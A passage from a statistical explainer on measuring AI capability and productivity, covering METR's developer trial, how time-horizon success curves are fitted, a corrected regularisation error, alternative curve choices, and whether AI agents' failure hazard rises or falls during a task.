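Here Δμ is ln 1.1, or 0.095, and Δσ²/2 is (0.81 − 1.44)/2, or −0.315. The ratio of means is exp(−0.22), or 0.80. A hundred tasks would take 165 hours instead of 205, although the median task would take 10% longer. A team that measured only the median might drop the tool, even though it reduces the team's total time on these tasks by a fifth.

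### What a randomised trial can identify

In most randomised trials, people do each task once, with permission to use AI assigned at random. Apart from sampling error, such a trial identifies the distributions of task times with and without AI. Lijo shows that these two distributions are enough to calculate the ratio of means. They also give the geometric mean ratio, which needs only the average logarithm in each group. The mean of ratios can't be calculated from them because it depends on how long the same task would have taken both with and without AI.

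If the tasks in the example above keep their order, so that the longest task without AI is also the longest with it, the mean of ratios is 1.15. If a task's time with AI were unrelated to its time without it, the mean of ratios would be 3.39. The trial would produce the same data in both cases.

A trial can also give only a range for the share of tasks that AI speeds up, and the ends of that range are called Makarov bounds. In the example, people finish 90% of tasks within three and a half hours with AI and 85% without it, so at least 5% of tasks must be quicker with AI. They finish 15% of tasks within 26 minutes with AI and 25% without it. That gap is 9 percentage points before rounding, so at least 9% of tasks must be slower with AI. The share that AI speeds up could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 91%.

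Narrowing this range requires more information about individual tasks. Having the same person do a task twice rarely helps, because they would already know the answer the second time.

### METR's developer trial

In a 2025 trial of this kind, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, which gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

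Becker and colleagues define the effect as the ratio of means minus one, but they estimate it with a regression on the logarithm of time:

ln T = α + β·AI + δ·ln F + ε

T is the time the task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast, made before the draw, of the time the task would take without AI, which helps account for how hard the task is. ε is the remaining variation. β is the difference in average log time between tasks with and without AI allowed that have the same forecast, so exp(β) is the ratio of their geometric mean times.

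Turning it into a ratio of means takes one more step. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

T = exp(α) · exp(β·AI) · F^δ · exp(ε)

The average time in each group therefore includes the mean of exp(ε) as a factor. If ε has the same distribution with and without AI, dividing one average by the other cancels that factor and leaves exp(β). Becker and colleagues state this condition in their appendix. For log-normal times, the condition means that Δσ² is zero. They estimate exp(β) − 1 at 19%, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

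Lijo reran the regression on METR's public data and got the same result, 18.8% before rounding. The remaining variation, σ, was slightly larger with AI (0.66) than without it (0.60). If the durations are log-normal, this difference multiplies the ratio of means by exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or 1.04, which raises the 18.8% to about 23%. Lijo also estimated the ratio of means using Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which does not assume equal spreads, and got 24.0%.

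Becker and colleagues report that dividing the raw averages gives a 34% increase. That figure is higher mainly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others.

The difference between 19% and 24% is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Lijo's 95% intervals run from −0.2% to 41.6% for the geometric mean ratio and from 0.4% to 53.2% for the ratio of means. The difference in spread could also be due to chance, because for log-normal times and this many tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two values of σ is about 0.06, as large as the difference.

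The trial also gives very little information about how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that developers may have been faster with AI on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

Before the trial, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. The 24% is a ratio of means, while the 20% is an average of each developer's own estimate of the ratio, weighted by the number of tasks they completed. Neither is the same summary as the measured 19% slowdown, but the choice of summary is very unlikely to explain why developers believed they were faster when the measurements showed they were slower.

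In METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools, the summaries differed in the other direction. For the nine developers who took part again, Lijo finds an 18% reduction in time using the regression on log time and a 25% reduction using the ratio of means. METR warns that selection affects these data, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

### What fitting costs

Estimating a spread as well as a level takes more data, and estimating a mean takes more than estimating a median. The table shows roughly how many finished tasks it takes for a 95% interval to reach no further than a factor of 1.25 either side of the estimate, if times really are log-normal:

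| σ | Median | Mean from a log-normal fit | Mean from a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 77 | 116 | 133 |
| 2 | 310 | 930 | 4,100 |

At σ = 0.5, fitting a distribution hardly improves the estimate of the mean. At σ = 2, a simple average needs more than four times as many tasks as the fit to be equally precise, because the average depends on how many of the rare, very long tasks happen to be in the sample. The fit uses all the tasks to estimate how long the rare ones are.

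The advantage of a fitted distribution depends on choosing the right family of distributions. Suppose nine tenths of a team's tasks have a median of one hour and one tenth have a median of 20 hours, and that each group is log-normal with σ = 0.5. The true mean is 3.3 hours. A single log-normal fitted to all the tasks has a mean of 2.3 hours, so a plan based on it would underestimate the total time by 30%. More data would not correct this error, though it would bring the simple average closer to the true mean. With complete data, an analyst can detect the problem by comparing the fitted mean with the simple average and by plotting the logarithms of the task times, which would show two separate peaks.

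When runs have a time limit, the fitted curve can't be checked against data beyond it, so the mean depends on the assumed tail. For Sonnet in ClawBench, the log-normal gives a mean run time of 19.5 minutes without a limit. Keeping the same curve up to 30 minutes but assuming a power law for the 17% of runs beyond it would give a mean of 18.3 minutes with an exponent of 3, 23.4 minutes with 2.5, 38.7 minutes with 2.2, and an infinite mean with 2 or less. All of these curves fit the recorded runs equally well, and only runs with a longer limit could show which is closest.

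## The time horizon as one point on a two-parameter curve

METR summarises each AI model's results with a two-parameter curve, much as the log-normal fits above used a level and a spread. The time horizon is the level. The other parameter, the slope, determines how often the AI model fails on tasks well below its horizon and succeeds on tasks well above it, so two AI models with the same horizon can differ greatly in both rates.

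### The success curve

Kwa and colleagues give the probability that an AI model completes a task with human time t as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success (the probability of success over the probability of failure) by 2^β. With β = 1, the odds halve, and with β = 0.6, they fall by about a third.

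The curve comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests. In its usual two-parameter version, analysts estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question from the answers people give. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, and assigns a slope to each AI model rather than to each task. Since there are far more tasks than AI models, this leaves fewer parameters to estimate. It also makes each AI model's horizon independent of the other models' results.

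Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w · [s ln p(t) + (1 − s) ln(1 − p(t))]

where the sum runs over all tasks. The weight w is 1/√n for a task from a family of n similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, as much as four unrelated tasks. The weights matter little. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the research note that also measured the errors in human times, Barry found that removing them changes horizons by less than 10%.

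Kwa and colleagues compute confidence intervals by refitting the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. They create each version by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. On the original suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even this wide interval covers only chance variation in which tasks and attempts are in the data. It assumes that the shape of the curve and the recorded human times are correct.

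### A median without a mean

The formula for p(t) is also the survival function of a log-logistic distribution, which gives the probability that a duration is longer than t. Here, the duration could be an attempt's breaking point, meaning the length (in human time) of the longest task the AI model could have completed on that attempt. The attempt succeeds if its breaking point is longer than the task, so the time horizon is the median breaking point.

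The logarithms of the breaking points follow a logistic distribution, a symmetric bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, with centre ln h and standard deviation 1.81/β. So h corresponds to exp(μ) in a log-normal, and 1.81/β corresponds to σ. The standard deviation is 1.8 for β = 1 and 3.0 for β = 0.6, and the latter is larger than the σ of any log-normal in the earlier examples.

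Nobody observes a breaking point, and whether the curve shows how the risk of failure changes during a task is a separate question. But treating p(t) as a survival function shows why METR could not have reported a mean instead. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its survival function. Far above h, p(t) is close to the power law (h/t)^β, and the area under the curve is infinite if β is one or less. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the area up to a task length of T hours is 4 ln(1 + T/4), which is 9.2 hours if the longest task takes 36 hours and 18.4 hours if it takes 396. The area grows without limit, by about another 9.2 hours for each further tenfold increase in T.

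Real AI models fall in this range. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes (β) between 0.77 and 1.0. Zhao notes that β is at most one exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the two published figures are enough to check. For these AI models, a mean would depend entirely on success rates for tasks much longer than any in METR's suite, while the median depends on them much less.

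### Two AI models with a four-hour horizon

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, and for p = 0.99 it is 1/99. Here are two AI models that both have a 50% horizon of four hours:

| | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 7 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours |
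| 20% horizon | 40 hours | 16 hours |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 94% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 70% | 80% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 40% | 33% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 30% | 20% |

The AI model with the steeper curve is better on every task shorter than four hours and worse on every longer one, a difference that a table of 50% horizons would not show. Someone who wants to hand over 15-minute jobs without checking them should prefer it, since it fails on 6% of them instead of 16%. Someone with eight-hour jobs whose results are quick to check might prefer the other model, because each success saves a day's work and a failure wastes little time.

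A slope of 0.6 is realistic. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the ratio between them implies a slope of 0.59.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons for the same AI model, but both come from one fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements of the model's reach and reliability. The 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β). Since β depends on all of the results, performance on very long tasks affects the 80% horizon.

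Suppose an AI model attempts equal numbers of one-hour, four-hour and 16-hour tasks and succeeds on 80%, 50% and 20% of them. The curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the 80% horizon is one hour. A new version completes 40% of the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. The best-fitting curve now has h = 6.5 hours and β = 0.62. The 80% horizon falls from one hour to 42 minutes, even though the new version still completes 80% of the one-hour tasks. A reader comparing only the two 80% horizons would wrongly conclude that the model had become less reliable.

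METR acknowledges this problem and says a more flexible curve would be better for anyone with a large enough benchmark, but its own suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. The 80% horizon was also something of an afterthought. A slower fitting method would be awkward because reproducing the full analysis takes roughly 300,000 separate fits.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon, but METR does not report one. In the example above, the 99% horizons of 7 seconds and 2.4 minutes differ by a factor of 21, though the 50% horizons are the same. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. Even with 300 independent tasks, an AI model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing them all. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no AI model could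 score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

### How failures on very short tasks flatten the curve

The fit gives the most weight to results that are very unlikely under the curve. A failure on a task at the horizon, where the predicted success rate is 50%, adds ln 0.5, or −0.69, to the sum that METR maximises. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ln 0.001, or −6.9, which is ten times as much.

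AI models sometimes fail at trivial tasks. In the original data, several models of the GPT-4 generation completed 97% or 98% of the software atomic actions. For a 15-second task, the steep curve in the table above predicts 99.9% success and the shallow one 98.4%. In 100 attempts at such tasks, a perfect score would be 4.5 times as likely under the steep curve as under the shallow one, but exactly two failures would be 54 times as likely under the shallow curve.

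For a strong AI model, failing at trivial tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon. These failures make the fitted curve's slope shallower, but the curve still has to match the results on longer tasks. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at four hours if β = 1 and at ten hours if β = 0.6. Results on very long tasks could show which curve is right, but METR's suite has few such tasks.

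Barry showed for METR that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Barry counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Other AI models' 50% horizons changed much less, probably because they were further below the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

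This does not mean that nine hours is the true figure. The failures on short tasks were real, and they matter to anyone who needs very high reliability. But they are weak evidence about tasks of eight or twelve hours, and they affect the 50% horizon only because a single two-parameter curve has to fit both short and long tasks.

### The regularisation error

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's code made every curve too shallow. The code multiplied the sum given earlier by 10, subtracted β², and maximised the result rather than the sum alone. Subtracting a penalty like β² is called regularisation, and it is a common way to stop a parameter from taking extreme values when there is little data. Here it pulled each slope towards zero, where the curve is flat and task length makes no difference to success.

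The effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the AI model was. A strong model completes most of the suite, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks, as in the example of four and ten hours. Flattening a weak model's curve moves the 50% point to shorter tasks. If the model completes 20% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 1 gives a horizon of 15 minutes and a slope of 0.6 gives 6 minutes. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

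On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the error by making the penalty too small to matter. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The change was smaller for earlier models, although their 80% horizons moved more. The original penalty had therefore made the newest models look better relative to the older ones.

### How much the choice of curve matters

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of turning the same results into a horizon. Several limit the influence of failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so a single failure can lower the log-likelihood by at most 5.3 (−ln 0.005). Another keeps the logistic curve but minimises squared errors, so a failure on a task with 99.9% predicted success counts four times as much as one at the horizon, instead of ten times. A third replaces the logistic with the Cauchy curve, which approaches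 100% much more slowly. Others use no formula and instead smooth the observed success rates, for example by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR lists horizons for some of these curves after a correction for errors in human times, along with the percentage by which the correction changed each one. Undoing the correction gives:

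| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, one slope for all AI models | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

Replacing the logistic with a Weibull curve or adding a ceiling changes the 50% horizon by only about 7%, while removing the AI model's own slope reduces it by 30%. Most of the alternatives gave recent AI models shorter 50% horizons than METR's method did, and many gave longer 80% horizons, as one would expect if METR's curves are too shallow. Barry did not spend long on each alternative and warns that some may contain mistakes.

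The choice of tasks can matter even more. Leaving out the 34 public tasks, out of 228, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this type of optimisation problem. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%.

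### When one slope for all AI models predicts better

As argued above, a single number omits the slope. But Barry's next test gives a reason to doubt that a good summary should therefore report a slope for each AI model, or perhaps use a curve with three or four parameters.

A curve with more parameters always fits the data at hand at least as well, so Barry compared the curves on data not used to fit them. For every pair of an AI model and a task family, Barry fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, then used it to predict those attempts. Leaving out whole families matters because a model's results on some tasks would help predict its results on similar ones. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. METR's usual method, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods performed almost equally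 well as one another, but none beat the shared-slope curve.

The regularisation error led Barry to the shared slope. There was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but there might be one to pull them towards their average. The predictions improved as Barry strengthened this pull, and in the limit all the slopes are equal.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models, for which separate slopes require 52 parameters and a shared slope requires 27. They measured accuracy with four scores, each under three weightings of the tasks, and the shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 resulting measures. Separate slopes did better on the measure that weights all tasks equally and uses a score restricted to horizons near 50%. That score penalises a horizon for every failure on a shorter task and every success on a longer one.

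The shared slope is more accurate here because the suite has too few tasks to estimate the differences between AI models' slopes well. Estimating each slope separately adds more error than ignoring the real differences does. These results therefore do not show that all models have the same slope, and an analyst with several times as many tasks might find separate slopes more accurate.

If AI models share a slope, their curves never cross, and the model with the longer 50% horizon has the higher predicted success rate at every task length. The figures for Opus 4.6 imply a shared slope of about 0.84, so every model's 80% horizon is about 19% of its 50% horizon. The shared slope and a model's 50% horizon determine its whole curve, so listing 80% horizons separately adds no information. The comparison of two AI models with four-hour horizons still shows how such models could differ, but the published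 slopes are too uncertain to say with confidence which real models do.

Extra parameters can still help if all AI models share them, since every result then helps estimate them. Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope curve by allowing a nonlinear relationship between human time and difficulty that is the same for all AI models.

### The point where AI and human curves cross

The crossing point of the AI and human success curves, the alternative horizon introduced earlier, shows what can happen when a one-number summary depends heavily on the slope. If the AI model's curve is steeper and starts out higher, it is more reliable than METR's participants on all tasks shorter than the crossing point. With h_H (about 98 minutes) and β_H for the human curve, the crossing is at

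t = (h^β / h_H^(β_H))^(1/(β − β_H))

On the original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.84, compared with a slope of 0.56 for people. Its curve crosses the human curve at 269 minutes.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives the 444 billion minutes mentioned earlier, which is about 844,000 years. The formula divides by the difference between the slopes, and this AI model's slope was only about 5% steeper than the human one. Keeping both 50% horizons fixed and changing only the AI model's slope gives:

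| Slope of Opus 4.5 compared with the human slope | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 20% steeper | 45 days |
| 10% steeper | 27 years |
| 5.1% steeper | 844,000 years |
| Equal | None |

METR's data cannot distinguish between these slopes. Even if the slopes were exactly right, the crossing point would describe tasks that neither people nor the AI model could do, because both curves predict a success rate of about four in a million there. The author who calculated the crossing point also warned against taking it literally.

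The result is just as sensitive to the human data. On 16-hour tasks, the human curve predicts a success rate of 22%, which is probably too low given METR's pay scheme. If the rate were 50% and people did as well as before on the shortest tasks, the human slope would fall from 0.56 to 0.37, and the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

The choice of human data even changes the ranking of AI models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a crossing point of 440 minutes with METR's human data, far behind Opus 4.5, but its crossing point falls to 39.4 minutes with the more successful humans, slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how often people succeeded.

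## Whether the success curve shows how failure risk changes during a task

A success curve compares different tasks, so it doesn't directly show how the risk of failure changes during a single task. For example, an AI model might complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. If the same curve is read as the history of one long task, the model has an 80% chance of still being on track after an hour's worth of work and a 50% chance after four. The curve would then also give the hazard, which is the risk of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far.

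Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task affects when supervisors should check an AI agent's work. If it falls, an agent that has worked correctly for four hours is less likely to fail in the fifth hour than it was in the first, so most checks should come early. If it rises, checks should become more frequent as the task goes on.

### A constant hazard and the half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, a hazard that stays the same for every minute of human time. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is the AI model's half-life:

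p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life alone determines the success curve. An AI model with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 19 minutes and its 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

A constant hazard would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them could end the attempt. This explains why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

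Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six AI models and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one parameter fewer. Ord called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

The constant-hazard model fitted the results for people less well. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, it predicts success on 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but METR's participants still had a success rate above 20% at twelve hours. Ord's essay gives the predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, which understates the gap, because under a constant hazard doubling the length of a task squares the success rate rather than halving it.

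### The Weibull fit and Ord's revision

The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter, κ, to the constant hazard:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below one and rises if κ is above one. With κ = 0.6, each doubling of the time worked reduces the hazard by 24%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Zhao reports that the resulting shape parameter, κ, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because of this analysis. The better fit alone proved little, since the Weibull has an extra parameter, but κ was significantly below one for every AI model, and this persuaded Ord.

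The table compares four curves with a one-hour horizon. The log-logistic, METR's own curve, has a slope β of 0.83, which makes it as steep at one hour as the Weibull with κ = 0.6.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
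| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 66% | 76% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 15% |

Lowering κ has much the same effect as making METR's slope shallower. If the human κ of 0.37 is right, people with the same 50% horizon as an AI model would fail more often than the model on short tasks and succeed more often on very long ones.

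The Weibull and the log-logistic are hard to tell apart where METR has most of its data. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. This gap depends on the fitted parameters, and in the table it is a factor of about five. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

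The shapes for individual AI models are uncertain too. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human one, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. Instead, its κ was similar to those of other AI models. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise.

The curve's shape also affects how much a lower hazard lengthens the horizon. Under a Weibull curve, halving the hazard throughout a task multiplies the horizon at every success rate by 2^(1/κ), which is 3.2 for κ = 0.6. The web version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), says that cutting the hazard throughout a task by some factor lengthens every horizon by that same factor, whatever the curve, but this is true only of a constant hazard, not in general.

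### Why a mixture of tasks seems to have a falling hazard

A κ below one does not by itself show that the hazard falls during a task, as it would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Their difficulty varies, and averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard curve even if the hazard is constant within each task.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an AI model and half are hard. On easy tasks its half-life is eight hours, so it has a constant 8% risk of failing in each hour. On hard tasks its half-life is one hour, so the risk is a constant 50% in each hour.

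| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The last column compares the average success rate at each length with the rate for tasks one hour shorter. The figure falls from 29% to 9% because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes, from about a third on one-hour tasks to less than 1% on eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the 50% and 80% horizons of this mixture would have κ = 0.83, well within the range that Hamilton found for leading AI models.

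Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay. The effect also weakens the argument based on every AI model having κ below one. The models all attempted much the same tasks, so if differences between tasks cause the pattern, it should appear for all of them.

Mixing could also explain the lower human κ. METR fits a separate curve to each AI model but a single curve to all its human participants, so the human curve averages over people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people are better at correcting their own mistakes.

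Zhao turned the warning into a precise result. The log-logistic curve with β = 1 shows how it works. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard λ, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is

∫ exp(−λt) · h exp(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is exactly METR's curve with a slope of one. The curve's hazard falls even though the hazard within each task is constant. Mixtures of constant hazards can also produce METR's curve with any slope below one, and any Weibull curve with κ of one or less.

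Tasks could also have hazards that rise or fall. In Zhao's statistical model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here k is the shape within a single task, s sets the time scale, and Z measures how hard the task is for its length. Survival analysts call Z the frailty. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k ≥ β, but with no smaller k. A Weibull curve gives the same kind of bound, so κ = 0.6 implies only that k ≥ 0.6.

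The bound is one-sided because averaging over tasks can make the hazard seem to fall faster than it does, but not more slowly. With β = 0.8, the success curve would be the same whether the hazard within each task fell (k = 0.8), stayed constant (k = 1) or rose steeply (k = 2). At the extreme, an AI model could always complete some tasks and never complete others, and the curve would show only the share of each kind at every length. More data of the same type would not remove this ambiguity, because even a perfectly measured curve has it. Within this statistical model, the curve settles the direction only if its slope is above one, in which case the hazard must rise.

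### What repeated runs add

If an AI model completes half of all two-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on each task, or it might always complete one half and always fail the other. If it attempted each task twice, it would succeed both times on 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises time-horizon measurements for not distinguishing such cases.

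The same paper cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and its rate of succeeding on eight out of eight attempts was 25%. If each task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, that rate would be 2% (0.61⁸). Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give the general rule that hidden differences between tasks raise the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

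METR's data show the same agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by AI model and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on human time.

Zhao uses this agreement to estimate k. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

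[exp(−Z(t/s)^k)]² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for any value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks if Z has the same distribution at every length. The curve for two successes in a row is therefore the single-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k), or by 1/k on a log2 time axis.

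If the hazard within tasks is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task, and the shift is exactly one doubling. It is larger if the hazard falls and smaller if it rises. For the three cases that share the β = 0.8 curve:

| k | Both runs succeed on tasks at the 50% horizon | Length at which both runs succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 33% | 0.42 × the 50% horizon |
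| 1 (constant hazard) | 36% | 0.50 × the 50% horizon |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 43% | 0.71 × the 50% horizon |

The differences are small, so estimating k takes many tasks with repeated runs. Zhao also proves a version of the result that does not assume the Weibull form. If the average hazard from the start of a task never increases with the task's length, the two curves are at least one doubling apart. A distance of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard, though it doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout the task.

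### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public data releases. The first has 170 tasks and the second has 228, but they share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. Zhao classed an AI model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. Five models in the first release and ten in the second met this threshold.

Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require a 95% interval for 1/k that lies entirely above one. No AI model had such an interval in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, but this does not rule out a falling hazard.

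For the frontier models in the first release, the evidence points towards a rising hazard. These estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, where a gap of an hour between starts begins a new batch:

| AI model | 1/k | 95% interval | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198 to 0.762 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.388 | 0.172 to 0.763 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124 to 0.535 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162 to 0.788 | 2.3 |
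| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030 to 0.608 | 4.1 |

All five intervals are below one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs and varied the choice of tasks and weights, all five stayed below one in eight of twelve versions of the analysis. For o3 and GPT-5, the single-run curves had slopes slightly above one, which would by itself imply a rising hazard, but Zhao gives no intervals for those slopes.

Another analysis of the same data gives similar values. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, averaged across AI models. In Zhao's statistical model this ratio equals 4^(1/k), so k would be about 1.6.

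In the second release, the result depends on whether the tasks are split by how METR obtained their human times. Nine of the ten frontier models have intervals below one when the analysis includes all tasks and all pairs of runs. None of the ten does when it includes only tasks whose times come from timed human attempts. Zhao could analyse six of the models on only the tasks whose times METR estimated, and none of those six has an interval below one.

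Splitting the tasks widens the intervals, because each analysis has fewer tasks, but it also changes the estimates. Across the AI models that Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. The last figure covers 13 models and the other two cover 20. Zhao suggests that the cause could be errors in the human times or a mix of tasks that changes with task length, but could not establish either. Comparing runs from different batches was possible for only five frontier models in this release, and three of them had intervals below one.

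### Assumptions that the data cannot check

The two-run calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together might share a server fault and so agree more often than independent runs would. This makes 1/k too small, so the hazard seems to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem only if the batches share nothing. For the five frontier models in the first release, it would take a large leftover correlation, 0.57 to 0.77, to bring the estimate up to one. In the second release, 0.26 would be enough for one frontier model. Zhao's test for extra correlation within batches is weak, detecting a true correlation of 0.1 in at most 13% of simulations.

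The calculation also assumes that the distribution of difficulty, Z, is the same for short and long tasks. This is doubtful because METR assembled its suite from sources that cover different lengths. Zhao repeated the analysis with only HCAST tasks and got the same counts of AI models below one. This gives the result some support, but HCAST tasks of different lengths might also differ in other ways.

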